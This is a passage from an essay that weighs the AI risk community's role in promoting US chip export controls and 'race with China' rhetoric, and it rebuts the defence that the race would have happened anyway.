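It would have been more reasonable for members to choose their warnings carefully. An adviser could tell officials that AI might escape human control, or help terrorists, without adding that America had to get there before China. Some people went further and argued that racing would itself make America less safe, as in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Habryka thought that anyone who took this line in Washington would lose credibility, and if he was right, that was a real loss. But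 people who give up their message to keep their influence have to show that they used that influence for something better.

Supporters of chip controls could also have asked the government to say publicly what America's lead was for and how much of it would be used for testing and caution. The government made no such promise when it announced the controls. The fairest criticism of the controls' safety-minded supporters is probably that they didn't ask for one, because their own argument for the policy depended on the lead being used that way.

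Loose talk of a race can also damage safety rules directly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) charges that comparisons with the nuclear arms race are now used as an excuse to abandon risk standards that engineers developed during that race. Its examples include a 2025 piece by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, the former Trump official. Someone who wants both strict safety standards and a lead over China has good reason not to give opponents of regulation that excuse.

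### "It would have happened anyway"

Defenders of the community can reply that none of this matters much, because China hawks and industry would have produced the race anyway. They are probably right about race rhetoric and the push to speed up at home. On the chip controls, they have a much stronger case that Washington would eventually have imposed something similar than that it would have done so in 2022.

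Even where the reply is true, it excuses less than it seems to. Suppose two factory owners each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. Each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. If that were a complete excuse, neither would be to blame, even though each did something they knew to be dangerous and together they killed every fish.

If Washington would have imposed broad chip controls by 2025 without the AI risk community's help, then the community is responsible for at most about three years of earlier restrictions and their effects, good or bad, and not for the whole rivalry. But its members still have to defend the advice they gave in 2020 or 2022 on the basis of what they knew then. If that advice was careless, the fact that hawks would have given it later does not excuse it.

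An official who was confident that a race was coming whatever they did could have been right to join in to make it safer. This defence holds only if they had good grounds for thinking the race inevitable and then tried to make it safer. It also uncomfortably resembles the argument for racing itself, in which every laboratory and government hurries because somebody else will build the technology if it does not.

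If the export controls were coming anyway, effective altruists deserve less blame for them, but they also had little reason to celebrate them as a success for their own policy work.
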